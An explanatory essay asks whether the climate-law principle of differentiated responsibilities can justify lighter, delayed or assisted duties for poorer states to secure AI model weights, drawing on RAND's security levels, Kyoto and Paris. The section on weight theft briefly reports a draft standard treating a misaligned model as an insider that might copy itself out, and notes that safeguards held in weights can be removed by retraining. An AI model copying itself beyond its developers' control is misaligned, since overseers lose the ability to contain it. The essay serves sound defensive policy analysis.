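# Common but differentiated responsibilities and the duty to secure AI model weights

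## What does the climate principle say, and what is a weight security duty?

Common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities (CBDR-RC) is a principle of international climate law. Under this principle, all states share a duty to protect the climate, but each state's obligations depend on its contribution to the problem and its means. States adopted the principle at the 1992 United Nations Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro and have argued over its meaning since.

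Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, so governments that worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks or weapons have reason to care who has a copy. A weight security duty would require a state to ensure that specified weights on its territory are protected against theft. Several writers have proposed applying the climate principle to AI governance in general. Extending it to weight security is a further step, inferred from the climate case.

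### The principle

The principle appears as Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration, a non-binding statement from the summit. It calls on all states to cooperate in protecting the Earth's ecosystem, but treats them differently because of "the different contributions to global environmental degradation". In its last sentence, the developed countries acknowledge a special responsibility because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and the technology and money they command.

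The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a binding treaty opened for signature at the same summit, uses a slightly different formula. Article 3(1) says that the parties should protect the climate system "on the basis of equity" and in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". It adds that developed countries "should take the lead". Because the article uses "should" rather than "shall", it guides the reading of the treaty's other duties more than it creates a duty of its own.

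The principle therefore rests on two grounds, contribution and capability. A state that did more to cause the problem has a greater duty to help solve it, much as a polluter pays for a clean-up. A state with more money and expertise should also do more, whatever its past. In 1992 both grounds applied to roughly the same countries, since the early industrialisers were also the rich ones, so negotiators could leave open which mattered more. The United States favoured capability. In a written statement on Principle 7, it accepted a leadership role based on its wealth and technical expertise, and rejected any reading that implied legal liability or reduced the responsibilities of developing countries.

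One ground can apply to a state without the other. The climate treaties treat Singapore and Qatar as developing countries, though both are rich. They can hardly plead lack of means, but they can still point to a small share of past emissions. Both grounds would seem to favour a poorer state, meaning a low- or middle-income one, if a foreign company stores a dangerous model in a data centre there. The state probably did nothing to create the model and may have few specialists able to guard it.

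A treaty can differentiate in three ways:

- A **lighter duty** is a permanently lower standard for some states. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits only for the industrialised countries on its list.
- A **delayed duty** is the same standard with a later deadline. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, allowed developing countries with low consumption ten extra years.
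- An **assisted duty** is the same standard with money, equipment or expertise from others. Article 4(3) of the UNFCCC obliges the richest parties to cover the agreed full cost of developing countries' reports on their emissions.

Lighter, delayed and assisted duties share a label, but the choice between them matters for the security of weights. A lighter duty would leave some copies permanently behind weaker defences, and a delayed duty would do so for some years. An assisted duty would change only who pays for the defences.

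### Weights and their theft

Most work on the subject starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US research organisation RAND (2024). It explains that the weights deserve more protection than other parts of an AI system because they are the product of everything expensive about building a model: the computing power, the data and the improvements in method. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs. To run the stolen model, he needs only its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent for roughly 750 words of text. The weights are also easier to guard than an idea, because they fill terabytes of storage, so moving them takes time and leaves traces, and because most people who use a model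 never need to read the file itself.

A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it can do neither with a stolen copy. As *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, safeguards such as limits on content often sit in the weights themselves or in layers closely tied to them, so anyone who has the file and knows how to retrain it can remove many of them.

The owner cannot undo a theft of model weights, because a thief can copy the file at almost no cost and no search could confirm that every copy is gone. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. The press reports behind the count concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Some developers publish their weights on purpose, and a weight security duty would have nothing to protect in these open-weight models.

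The possible thieves range from hobbyists to the intelligence services of major powers. RAND listed 38 ways to reach a model's weights, most of which have been used against real targets. They include unpatched software, stolen passwords, tampered equipment, bribery and armed break-in. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The experts RAND consulted broadly agreed that insiders are a serious danger. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from 2026, also counts the model itself as an insider, since a misaligned system might try to copy itself out.

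One of RAND's caveats complicates any duty that falls on states. Its analysis mostly assumes that a foreign government is stealing in secret. RAND warned that protection will be much harder than the analysis implies where a country's own intelligence services use state power against organisations on its soil. A holder state (one on whose territory a covered model's weights are stored or run) may therefore be both the guardian of the weights and a plausible thief. Extra money for security would not solve this problem, which is not tied to national income.

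### The five security levels

RAND set out five security levels to say how much protection is enough. It defined each level by the strongest attacker the system should withstand, then assigned security measures to the levels. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and worked with them to estimate how feasible each method of attack would be for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. It generally placed a measure in the lowest level at which the attack it counters scored above 1. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

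| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Examples of what RAND's benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, ordinary cloud security |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
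| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, integrity tests for staff, four layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. Excellent encryption is of little use if a poorly guarded copy of the weights sits on another machine, or if an engineer with access takes a bribe. The higher security levels therefore combine limits on access, special hardware, vetted staff and guarded sites, which makes them very expensive and inconvenient.

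RAND's experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 of the scale, but their views on levels 4 and 5 ranged from the claim that level 3 measures would already stop everyone to the claim that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. RAND cautioned that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A treaty could use the levels as shared terms, but its drafters would still have to write rules that an inspector could check.

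Work has begun on a standard for level 5, which RAND called "currently not possible" in 2024. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026 for a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from leading AI companies. The standard is designed to withstand an attacker equivalent to a thousand people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The weights would be kept in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection. Each enclave would occupy a single site, and a physical cap on its outgoing bandwidth would stop the weights from leaving even if every other defence failed. The buildings would follow US government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets.

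Some of this does not exist yet. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, still rely on the host computer's processor for part of their memory protection, and commercial chip makers do not design against physical attack. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. If it cannot, reaching the top level depends on what the holder state can provide as well as what the company spends.

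RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends the approach beyond weights, applying a parallel set of five levels to the know-how behind AI systems. This know-how can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so a state could guard every file on its territory and still lose what a rival needs to build a similar system.

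Developers mostly use the 2024 scale to set goals. In its safety framework, reviewed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind recommends security roughly in line with RAND's level 2 for models that pass its first thresholds for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It recommends level 4 for models that could automate AI research, with the proviso that the whole frontier industry must adopt that level.

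Anthropic has its own security grades. In May 2025 it amended a footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* so that the security standard then known as ASL-3 no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders controlled by a state. The standard therefore does not match RAND's level 3, which is partly meant to protect against insiders. Version 3 of the policy seems stricter. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi reports that the policy requires protection against insiders, recommends that the industry extend this protection to cover everyone up to the chief executive, and refers to RAND's level 4.

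None of these statements is a test result. A company that aims for level 2 may fall short of it or exceed it, and outsiders have little evidence to judge by. The task force's timetable implies that the leading companies were still years away from level 5 in March 2026.

### What existing law and proposed agreements ask

Much of this protection is voluntary. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) note in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that some US companies have made security commitments, but they question whether self-regulation will hold up under competition. In the European Union, however, Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act obliges providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect them from unauthorised access, release or theft (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). An accompanying code of practice specifies measures such as encryption, insider controls and simulated attacks,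 and covers the possibility that a model copies itself out of the developer's control. This duty binds companies but does not make a state answerable to other states for a theft on its soil.

It is less certain whether any treaty in force imposes a weight security duty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI, has drafted an agreement with notes on precedent for each article. The notes draw on treaties about nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, missiles and warships. Those treaties contain many duties to declare dangerous things, guard them and open them to inspection, but none mentions model weights. However, the notes list precedents and do not survey all treaties in force. A more general treaty might cover weights without naming them, and so might the customary duty of states to take care that their territory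 does not become a source of harm to others. As far as these materials show, an express weight security duty between states exists only as a proposal.

Even MIRI's draft addresses weight security indirectly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would control AI chiefly through chips, because they are scarce, expensive and hard to hide. Article V would require every party to find all clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to move them into declared facilities within 120 days. Each party would file a register of these clusters and update it every 90 days. Article VII would put the facilities under continuous verification, using inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use, and would require the chips to be turned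 off where verification fails.

Articles V and VII contain no express duty to guard weights against theft, although chip clusters are easier to protect once they are declared and monitored. The closest provisions apply to the inspectors, who may not remove storage devices or data from a training facility under Article IV, and to the agreement's technical body, which can request copies of models in training and must maintain "robust security practices". MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, goes slightly further. It describes Article VII as having the technical body coordinate fit-for-purpose security standards at monitored facilities, but does not specify a security level.

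MIRI's draft already differentiates, though not by wealth. Article VII lets verification vary between facilities according to how likely each is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. Scher and colleagues concede that this could damage the agreement if states come to see it as unfair. An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, offered poorer states more. All parties would have funded its international agency's regular budget on a scale derived from the United Nations scale, which tracks national income. States could also have made voluntary contributions to help members build capacity, loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's network of nuclear security support centres. The training limits were the same for everyone, but states would have paid different amounts. This resembles an assisted duty,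 although the money was not earmarked for weight security. In the later version, the members of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, fund the regular budget.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, addresses weights more directly. It argues that states should treat dangerous AI somewhat as they treat the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction. Its nonproliferation programme includes information security, which means keeping model weights and sensitive research away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Two other elements cover chips and the safeguards built into AI systems. It is a strategy paper and contains no treaty text setting out what a holder state would owe if a theft succeeded.

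The number of states that would have a security duty depends on where the weights are kept, and proposals differ on this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in a small number of places, perhaps the data centre that trained it and a few others, with security that another party can check. Otherwise nobody could be sure they had monitored every use of the model. Under that plan, most poorer states would have no duty, because a handful of states would carry the whole burden.

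*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers distributing weights more widely, to licensed companies or public agencies in each participating country, if systems are secure enough and use is monitored to prevent copying. One reason it gives for sharing access is fairness, since everyone bears some of the risk from AI and should have some of the benefit. A poorer state that gained this kind of access would become a holder state. Sharing weights for reasons of fairness would therefore create cases in which a state could claim a lighter duty to secure them.

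### A duty tied to the hazard

A hazard-based duty is stricter the more dangerous the thing held is, regardless of who holds it. RAND's scale suits such a duty because it starts from the attacker that a given model might attract. Google DeepMind's framework already works this way inside one company. The recommended security level rises as a model's dangerous abilities grow, wherever the servers are. Applied between states, the rule would require poor and rich countries to protect the same weights equally well, on the reasoning that a thief needs only the least protected copy.

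Regulators sometimes consider both hazard and means when they set requirements. Mitch and colleagues studied seven US security regimes, in fields that include nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found a common principle of proportionality, under which regulators adjust requirements to both the risk an organisation poses and its capacity to comply. If a small clinic poses less risk than a large hospital and has less capacity to comply, both adjustments favour lighter requirements for the clinic. The adjustments conflict for a poorer state that holds the weights of a highly dangerous model, because the risk justifies the strictest standard and the lack of means justifies leniency.

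Can the climate principle justify giving poorer states a lighter duty to secure the weights of dangerous AI models, more time to meet it, or help in meeting it? Or could one stolen copy do so much harm that every state holding such weights must meet the same standard from the first day, with only who pays open to negotiation?

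## What happened when the climate regime exempted developing countries by list?

The UNFCCC turned the principle into obligations by listing countries in Annex I and Annex II and leaving every other state in a third group. Its drafters could have used a formula instead, such as a threshold of income or of emissions per head, which states could cross as they changed.

### The annexes and Article 4(7)

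| Group | Members | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I | Members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of industrial states, plus Russia and other former communist states in Europe | Adopt policies to limit emissions, with the aim of returning to 1990 levels by 2000 |
| Annex II | The OECD states in Annex I | Also pay for developing countries' reports and agreed measures, and promote the transfer of technology |
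| Neither | Everyone else, 129 countries by 1997 | Only the duties all parties share, such as counting emissions and running a national climate programme |

The climate treaty, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 15 December 1993* (1994), gave some countries lighter duties, later deadlines and assistance. Only Annex I states had an emissions aim. They had to submit their first report within six months of joining, while developing countries had three years and the least developed could report when they chose. Annex II states provided the assistance. The former communist states received "a certain degree of flexibility", including some say over the baseline year for their emissions.

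Under Article 4(7), how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on the effective implementation by developed country parties" of the promises on money and technology. It will also take into account developing countries' "first and overriding priorities", which are economic development and ending poverty. A donor could read the article as a forecast that poor states will do little without help, while a recipient could read it as a condition that removes the duty if no money comes. The reporting rules fit the recipient's reading better, since a developing country's three-year reporting deadline could run from the day funding became available instead of the day it joined.

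Under the climate regime, waiting for the money adds some tonnes of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. If drafters copied Article 4(7) into a weight security treaty, a holder state could argue that it had no duty to protect the weights until the money arrived, and thieves could steal them in the meantime.

### Kyoto's targets and the Soviet windfall

Most Annex I states were soon on course to miss their aim for 2000. At a conference in Berlin in 1995, the parties agreed to negotiate stronger commitments for Annex I states and ruled out any new ones for developing countries. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 therefore set binding limits for only 38 industrial and former communist states, which together had to bring their emissions in 2008–2012 at least 5% below 1990 levels.

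Targets differed within the list too. The main ones required the European Union to cut emissions by 8% and Japan by 6%, while Russia only had to return to its 1990 level (Woerdman 2005, *Hot Air Trading under the Kyoto Protocol*). Each listed state received allowances equal to its limit and could buy spare ones from another. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, it could also pay for a project that reduced emissions in a developing country and count the credits towards its own target.

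The listed states that stayed in the protocol together emitted far less than these targets allowed. In *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*, Morel and Shishlov (2014) calculated that these 36 states had a joint target of 4% below the base year and finished 24% below it. In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) used the final data and found that only nine of the 36 had emitted more than their limits. Those nine, which included Japan, Spain and Norway, made up the difference with units from abroad, so all 36 complied.

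Most of the surplus came from an economic collapse. Industry in the former Soviet bloc shrank so much after 1990 that the region's emissions fell by about 2.2 billion tonnes a year before anyone signed the protocol. The targets still used the earlier level as their baseline, so Russia and its neighbours received allowances for emissions that had already disappeared. These allowances, which critics called "hot air", equalled 18.5% of the group's base-year emissions, or more than three quarters of the 24% fall. According to Morel and Shishlov, negotiators knew about the hot air in 1997 and expected the United States to buy much of it.

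Morel and Shishlov also calculated that, without the windfall, the joint target would have been 22.5% below the base year and the 36 states would have missed it by only 32 million tonnes a year. Credits for forests or for projects in developing countries would have closed that gap. The other listed states therefore came close to keeping their promises, but the financial crisis helped them. Annual emissions in the developed countries, including the United States, fell by 1.5 billion tonnes between 2007 and 2009. Compliance under these conditions is weak evidence that the protocol changed what states did.

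### How the United States and Canada left

Five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. The resolution opposed any agreement that set new limits for Annex I countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries within the same period (Congressional Record, 1997). It separately opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy.

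When Senator Jeff Bingaman asked whether the resolution required identical commitments, Byrd replied that it did not, and that each country should accept binding commitments "of a pace and kind consistent with their industrialization". That is close to the climate principle itself. Byrd objected to a complete exemption, above all for large emitters such as China. Hagel went further, calling the need for a treaty "questionable" and arguing that scientists had not yet established that there was a problem. Byrd conceded that some of the resolution's supporters might want to kill the treaty, but said he was not one of them. The unanimous vote therefore covered at least two positions, and a different list could have satisfied only Byrd's.

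The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President* (2001), George W. Bush opposed the protocol because it exempted 80% of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the US economy. These reasons match the resolution's two conditions. Eighty per cent is roughly the exempt countries' share of the world's population. Their share of emissions was smaller, about 61% even in 2010 by Morel and Shishlov's figures.

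The protocol could take effect only once it covered states responsible for 55% of the listed countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Without the United States, reaching that threshold required ratification by Russia, which had one of the easiest targets. The protocol entered into force in 2005, after Russia ratified.

Canada left later, having ratified the protocol in 2002 with a target of 6% below 1990 emissions (Toronto Star, *Hitting Bottom*, 2011). When it announced its withdrawal in December 2011, the latest data put its emissions more than 35% above 1990, according to the news report *Canada's Kyoto withdrawal under fire from China* (2011). In a statement reproduced in *Canada out of Kyoto* (Maclean's), the environment minister, Peter Kent, argued that compliance would send C$14 billion to other countries while global emissions kept rising because the protocol did not cover the United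 States or China. He also blamed an earlier government for signing with no intention of meeting the target and then doing nothing for years.

The withdrawal took effect in December 2012, two weeks before the commitment period ended, so Canada never had to buy the missing allowances. Morel and Shishlov describe the protocol's binding nature as "rather limited and virtual in practice". Without the United States and Canada, its limits applied to 24% of 2010 world emissions instead of 39%.

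### Emissions outside the list

World greenhouse gas emissions rose by about a third between 1990 and 2010. The Senate had warned in its resolution that developing countries' emissions could overtake those of the United States and the rest of the OECD as early as 2015. For carbon dioxide, this had happened by 2009, when developing countries produced 53% of the world total and industrial countries 44%.

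Most of this growth would have come anyway as poor countries industrialised, but some of it may have moved from the listed states. When a government makes emissions expensive, a steel or chemicals firm can produce in a country without a limit and ship the goods back. Economists call this carbon leakage. Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, tried to measure it by comparing countries' domestic emissions with their carbon footprints. A country's domestic emissions come from everything produced on its soil, and its footprint also includes the emissions embodied in its net imports. A washing machine made in China for a German buyer counts towards China's domestic emissions and Germany's footprint.

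Aichele and Felbermayr calculated footprints from tables that record what each industry buys from others at home and abroad, which let them trace a product's components to the countries that made them. Their data ran from 1995 to 2007 and covered 40 countries that produced more than 80% of world emissions. Between 1997–2000 and 2004–2007, average domestic emissions per head grew by 4% in countries with Kyoto targets and by 20% in countries without them.

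That difference could mislead, because a government that expected its emissions to stay low anyway would have been readier to accept a target. Aichele and Felbermayr therefore looked for something that predicts a Kyoto commitment but has no effect of its own on emissions. They mainly used membership of the International Criminal Court, along with the membership of nearby countries and past population growth. Governments that favour multilateral treaties tended to join both the court and the protocol, but joining a court for war crimes should not affect a country's emissions.

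Estimated this way, a Kyoto commitment reduced domestic emissions by about 7% compared with what they would otherwise have been. The listed countries' carbon footprints, which include emissions from imported goods, did not fall, and their net imports of carbon rose by about 17 percentage points as a share of domestic emissions. The result held when Aichele and Felbermayr removed China from the sample, although the reduction in domestic emissions shrank to about 5%.

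The study's results should be read with caution. Its data end in 2007, a year before the limits began to apply, so it measures how governments and firms prepared for them. Most countries in the sample ratified in 2002, just as China entered the World Trade Organization and its exports took off. Even with China excluded from the sample, Chinese goods still count in other countries' imports, so if the surge reached Europe more than other regions, it could look like an effect of Kyoto. Simulations mostly give lower figures for leakage. In one that Aichele and Felbermayr ran, extra emissions elsewhere cancelled only 6.5% of the OECD's savings. Others they cite range from 15% to more than 100%. Some leakage is likely, but nobody can say with confidence whether it undid a small part of Kyoto's savings or all of them.

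A lighter duty to secure weights in some countries would create a similar incentive, since a company could save money by storing its models there. Copying a file to another country is also much easier than moving a steelworks. The carbon studies cannot show how many companies would move their models.

### Why the list froze

Article 4(2)(f) of the convention required the parties to review the annexes by the end of 1998, but allowed them to amend the annexes only "with the approval of the party concerned". A developing country could also volunteer for the Annex I aim under Article 4(2)(g). The convention did not move a state automatically when its income or emissions passed some level.

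The convention let exempt countries choose whether to join Annex I, and few had any reason to do so. In 1992 a place in Annex I meant a loose aim and some reporting. After the Kyoto Protocol was adopted in 1997, it was likely to mean a binding limit, and a state that joined would also lose its claim to assistance and its right to sell credits under the Clean Development Mechanism. A few small European states, among them Malta and Cyprus, did later ask to join.

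South Korea joined the OECD in 1996, a year before Kyoto, and still had no emissions target. In the Senate debate, Hagel named South Korea and Singapore among the economies the treaty would wrongly leave out. Bingaman, who was more sympathetic to the negotiations, said there was "a world of difference between South Korea and Gambia", although the convention put them in the same group. Both countries grew richer over the following decades but stayed in that group.

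The Gulf states are a slightly different case. Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates already had high incomes from oil and gas in 1992, so if wealth was the test, they should not have been exempt even then. They also have a further claim under Articles 4(8) and 4(10) of the convention, which require the parties to consider countries that depend heavily on income from fossil fuels, because action on climate change may hurt their economies.

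### Was the exemption to blame?

Critics say the exemption made the treaty ineffective because it left out the countries where emissions were growing fastest, encouraged industry to move to them, and gave the United States and Canada a reason to leave. Defenders consider the exemption fair and blame rich states for failing to lead. The parties, including the rich ones, had agreed in the convention's preamble that developed countries produced the largest share of past and current emissions and that developing countries' emissions would have to grow. The Indian Centre for Science and Environment's *Look who's talking!* replied to Bush that the "population centres" he complained of contributed an insignificant amount. This was wrong about China as a whole, which Bush correctly called the world's second largest emitter, but fair about the average Indian, who accounted for 0.85 tonnes of carbon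 dioxide in 1995, compared with 19.26 for the average American, in Aichele and Felbermayr's data.

Rich states' record before Kyoto supports the exemption's defenders. Senator John Chafee told the Senate in 1997 that only a handful of the 35 industrial countries were expected to meet their emissions aim for 2000, and that the United States would miss it by an estimated 13%. Binding limits did not yet put their industries at a disadvantage, so the exemption can hardly explain the failure. Western Europe and Japan later met their Kyoto targets, with some purchased emissions credits, while competing with the same exempt countries that Bush and Kent complained about. The United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice, although that treaty has no list of exempt states. A broader Kyoto would probably have won Byrd's vote and still lost many others.

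The numbers support the critics. Shishlov and colleagues estimate that if the United States and Canada had taken part, they would have reduced the group's surplus by about 1 billion tonnes a year, roughly the amount by which the two exceeded their targets. If both had met their targets at home, global emissions would have been lower by that amount. But annual carbon dioxide emissions worldwide grew by 7.2 billion tonnes between 1995 and 2007. The listed states could not have offset that growth even by meeting all their Kyoto targets, and deeper cuts would only have delayed its effects.

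Leakage partly supports both sides. It happens because some states have no emissions limit, as critics argue. But the goods went to buyers in rich countries, whose consumption did not fall, and a defender can reasonably count that as part of those countries' failure to lead.

On this evidence, the defenders are right about the 1990s and the critics about what followed. It was reasonable to ask the industrial states to go first, but much less reasonable to write an exemption with no end date and let each country that benefited decide when to give it up. Kyoto could survive the mistake partly because emissions are an additive problem, in which each state's effort adds to a total, so a tonne saved in Denmark still counts if South Korea saves nothing.

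A treaty on model weights could avoid a list that never changes by tying any special terms to a measure that tracks a country's circumstances, such as national income, with a fixed date for review. It would need to avoid such a list because the facts behind it would change faster than they did for the climate. South Korea took decades to become rich, whereas a poorer state could become a holder state as soon as a foreign company loads a model onto a local server.

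## What happened when the Paris Agreement let each country set its own duties?

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 requires every party to make a pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution, but lets each decide what to promise. It has no list of countries that must cut their emissions. Common rules on timing and reporting let other governments see whether the pledges are growing and whether countries are acting on them.

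### From the list to the pledge

Governments gave up the list in stages. At Copenhagen in 2009, they failed to agree on a successor to Kyoto, but rich countries promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and both rich and poor countries submitted voluntary targets afterwards. In Durban two years later, all parties agreed to negotiate a deal that would apply to everyone. In Warsaw in 2013, they invited each country to submit its intended contribution before the Paris conference. Most governments had already chosen their targets by the time negotiators met in Paris, so there was little need for a list.

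In November 2014 the United States and China issued a joint announcement that restated the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, adding the words "in the light of different national circumstances". Those words went into Article 2(2) of the agreement, under which the parties are to reflect equity and the principle as restated. Rich and developing countries could both sign because they could interpret the words differently. A rich country could argue that circumstances change, so China's or South Korea's share of the duty should grow with its economy. A developing country could reply that the principle was still there in full, and that past emissions are among a country's circumstances.

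The agreement still refers to developed and developing countries but defines neither (Moosmann, 2025, *A First Look at Biennial Transparency Reports Under the Paris Agreement*). Belarus and Türkiye, both listed in Annex I of the 1992 convention, each stated in their first report that they consider themselves developing countries under Paris.

### The pledge cycle

Article 4, printed in the Dutch government's Officiële Bekendmakingen, obliges each party to "prepare, communicate and maintain" a series of pledges and to pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving them, but not to succeed. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol when it was about to breach it by missing a binding target, whereas missing a target is not itself a breach of the Paris Agreement.

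Countries submit a new pledge every five years. Each pledge is meant to go further than the last and to reflect the country's "highest possible ambition" in line with common but differentiated responsibilities. No body can reject a weak pledge, although the International Court of Justice has since found that countries' freedom to set their own pledges has limits. Governments also hold a global stocktake every five years, starting in 2023, but it assesses their collective progress rather than each country's.

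Some differentiation survives in Article 4(4), under which developed countries "should" keep taking the lead with targets that cover their whole economies. Developing countries are to move towards such targets over time. The last draft said "shall", and the US delegation objected on the final day because a binding target might have required Senate consent. The secretariat then read out the change to "should" as a technical correction.

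Pledges differ in kind as well as size. The United Kingdom has promised to cut its emissions to at least 81% below the 1990 level by 2035. Sri Lanka has promised to emit 20.09% less than it would under business as usual, but only 8.11 percentage points of that reduction are unconditional, according to the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Commonwealth Countries’ First Biennial Transparency Reports Review* (2026). The rest depends on international support.

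These conditional pledges bring back the bargain of Article 4(7) of the UNFCCC, in which poor countries' action depends on rich countries' money. They are hard to check. Many countries do not describe the conditions, according to the UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026). The lead reviewers, who head the expert teams that examine countries' reports, agreed that the teams should leave each country to judge whether its conditions have been met. If the country finds that the support fell short, the reviewers normally do not assess its progress towards the conditional target, so their review cannot find that it broke its pledge.

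### One rulebook, with exceptions a country grants itself

Unlike achieving a pledge, reporting and review are binding legal obligations, as C2ES (2025), a US climate think tank, stresses. Article 13 requires every party to report its emissions and its progress towards its pledge, normally every two years, in a biennial transparency report. Outside experts review the report, and other governments can ask questions about it.

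Under the UNFCCC, Annex I countries followed one set of reporting rules and all other countries followed a looser set. The Paris Agreement has a single set, with flexibility for "those developing country Parties that need it in the light of their capacities". These reporting rules are the closest model in climate law for pairing a duty to secure model weights with assistance. Every country starts from the same standard, a country that cannot meet it has to say where and why, and Article 13 provides for help with closing the gap.

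The UNFCCC's *Compilation of examples of the application of flexibility provisions* (2026) describes the procedure. A developing country decides for itself whether it needs flexibility. It must then name the rule concerned, briefly explain what capacity it lacks, and set its own estimated date for improving. Expert reviewers may not question the decision or ask whether the country could have met the full rule.

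Twelve provisions allow this in the content of the reports:

| Subject | Full rule | Minimum with flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Gases | Seven greenhouse gases | Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, plus any others the country has reported before or covers in its pledge or in carbon trading |
| Years covered | Every year since 1990 | The reference year of the pledge, and every year from 2020 |
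| Age of the latest data | Two years | Three years |
| Main sources, which need closer analysis | Those that make up 95% of emissions | Those that make up 85% |
| Sources small enough to leave out | Under 0.05% of national emissions or 500,000 tonnes, whichever is lower | Under 0.1% or 1 million tonnes, whichever is lower |
| Uncertainty | Numerical estimates | A discussion in words for the main sources |
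| Quality control (two provisions) | A plan and regular checks | Optional but encouraged |
| Effects of climate policies | Estimates where possible | Optional but encouraged |
| Projections (three provisions) | At least 15 years ahead | Optional; a country that makes them may use a simpler method or stop at the end year of its pledge |

Under most of these exceptions, a country must still meet a minimum requirement. It can omit some industrial gases, for instance, but must report carbon dioxide and any gas it has reported before. Only quality control, projections and the estimated effects of policies become optional.

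The 75 parties that are least developed countries or small island states may report whenever they choose, without having to claim a lack of capacity. Any developing country that needs it can also get easier terms for the review, such as three months instead of one to comment on the draft findings. The lead reviewers decided in May 2026 that a country does not have to give a reason or a date for these procedural concessions.

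Azerbaijan's report gives an example of a claim. The government supplied emissions figures for only 1990 and 2020–2022. It cited a shortage of time and expertise, and a language barrier that made the international guidelines hard for local officials to use. It planned to have the relevant sections translated into Azerbaijani. It left out projections because it lacked data and modelling skills, and aimed to improve in time for its third report. It was vaguer about uncertainty, saying that the official software had bugs and that it would do better in later reports "when analytical tools are available". Readers can learn a good deal from this about what help Azerbaijan needs, but they could use only some of the dates to hold it to account.

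### How countries used the flexibility

The first reports were due on 31 December 2024. By mid-April 2025, 66 developing countries had filed one, and 47 of them (71%) had used at least one of the twelve provisions, according to the UNFCCC's *Biennial transparency reports and national inventory reports* (2025). That percentage covers only the countries that had reported, and those with the least capacity were probably among the ones that had not.

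Developing countries often used flexibility for projections. Moosmann counted 17 that left projections out of reports filed by the deadline, several of which said they would include them next time. The Commonwealth Secretariat examined 23 of its members' reports and found that 13 had claimed flexibility. Trinidad and Tobago and South Africa claimed the most, covering years, gases, quality control and the length of projections. Nigeria, Gabon and Malaysia applied it to fewer items. Pakistan claimed it for its records of the support it had received, which none of the twelve flexibility provisions covers.

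A country's wealth did not determine whether it used the flexibility provisions. Brunei, a rich oil producer, used them to start its emissions series in 2010 instead of 1990, while Ghana stated that they did not apply to its report. One would expect this when each country judges its own case. It may be harmless in a report on emissions, since Brunei gained little by leaving out two decades of data. Countries would be more tempted to claim an exception that saved them the cost of guarding a data centre.

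The Commonwealth Secretariat also found that countries claiming no flexibility described nearly the same weaknesses as those that did claim it. Across the 23 reports, 16 countries mentioned limited data and 13 mentioned a lack of expertise in the methods. The number of claims is therefore a poor measure of how many countries fall short.

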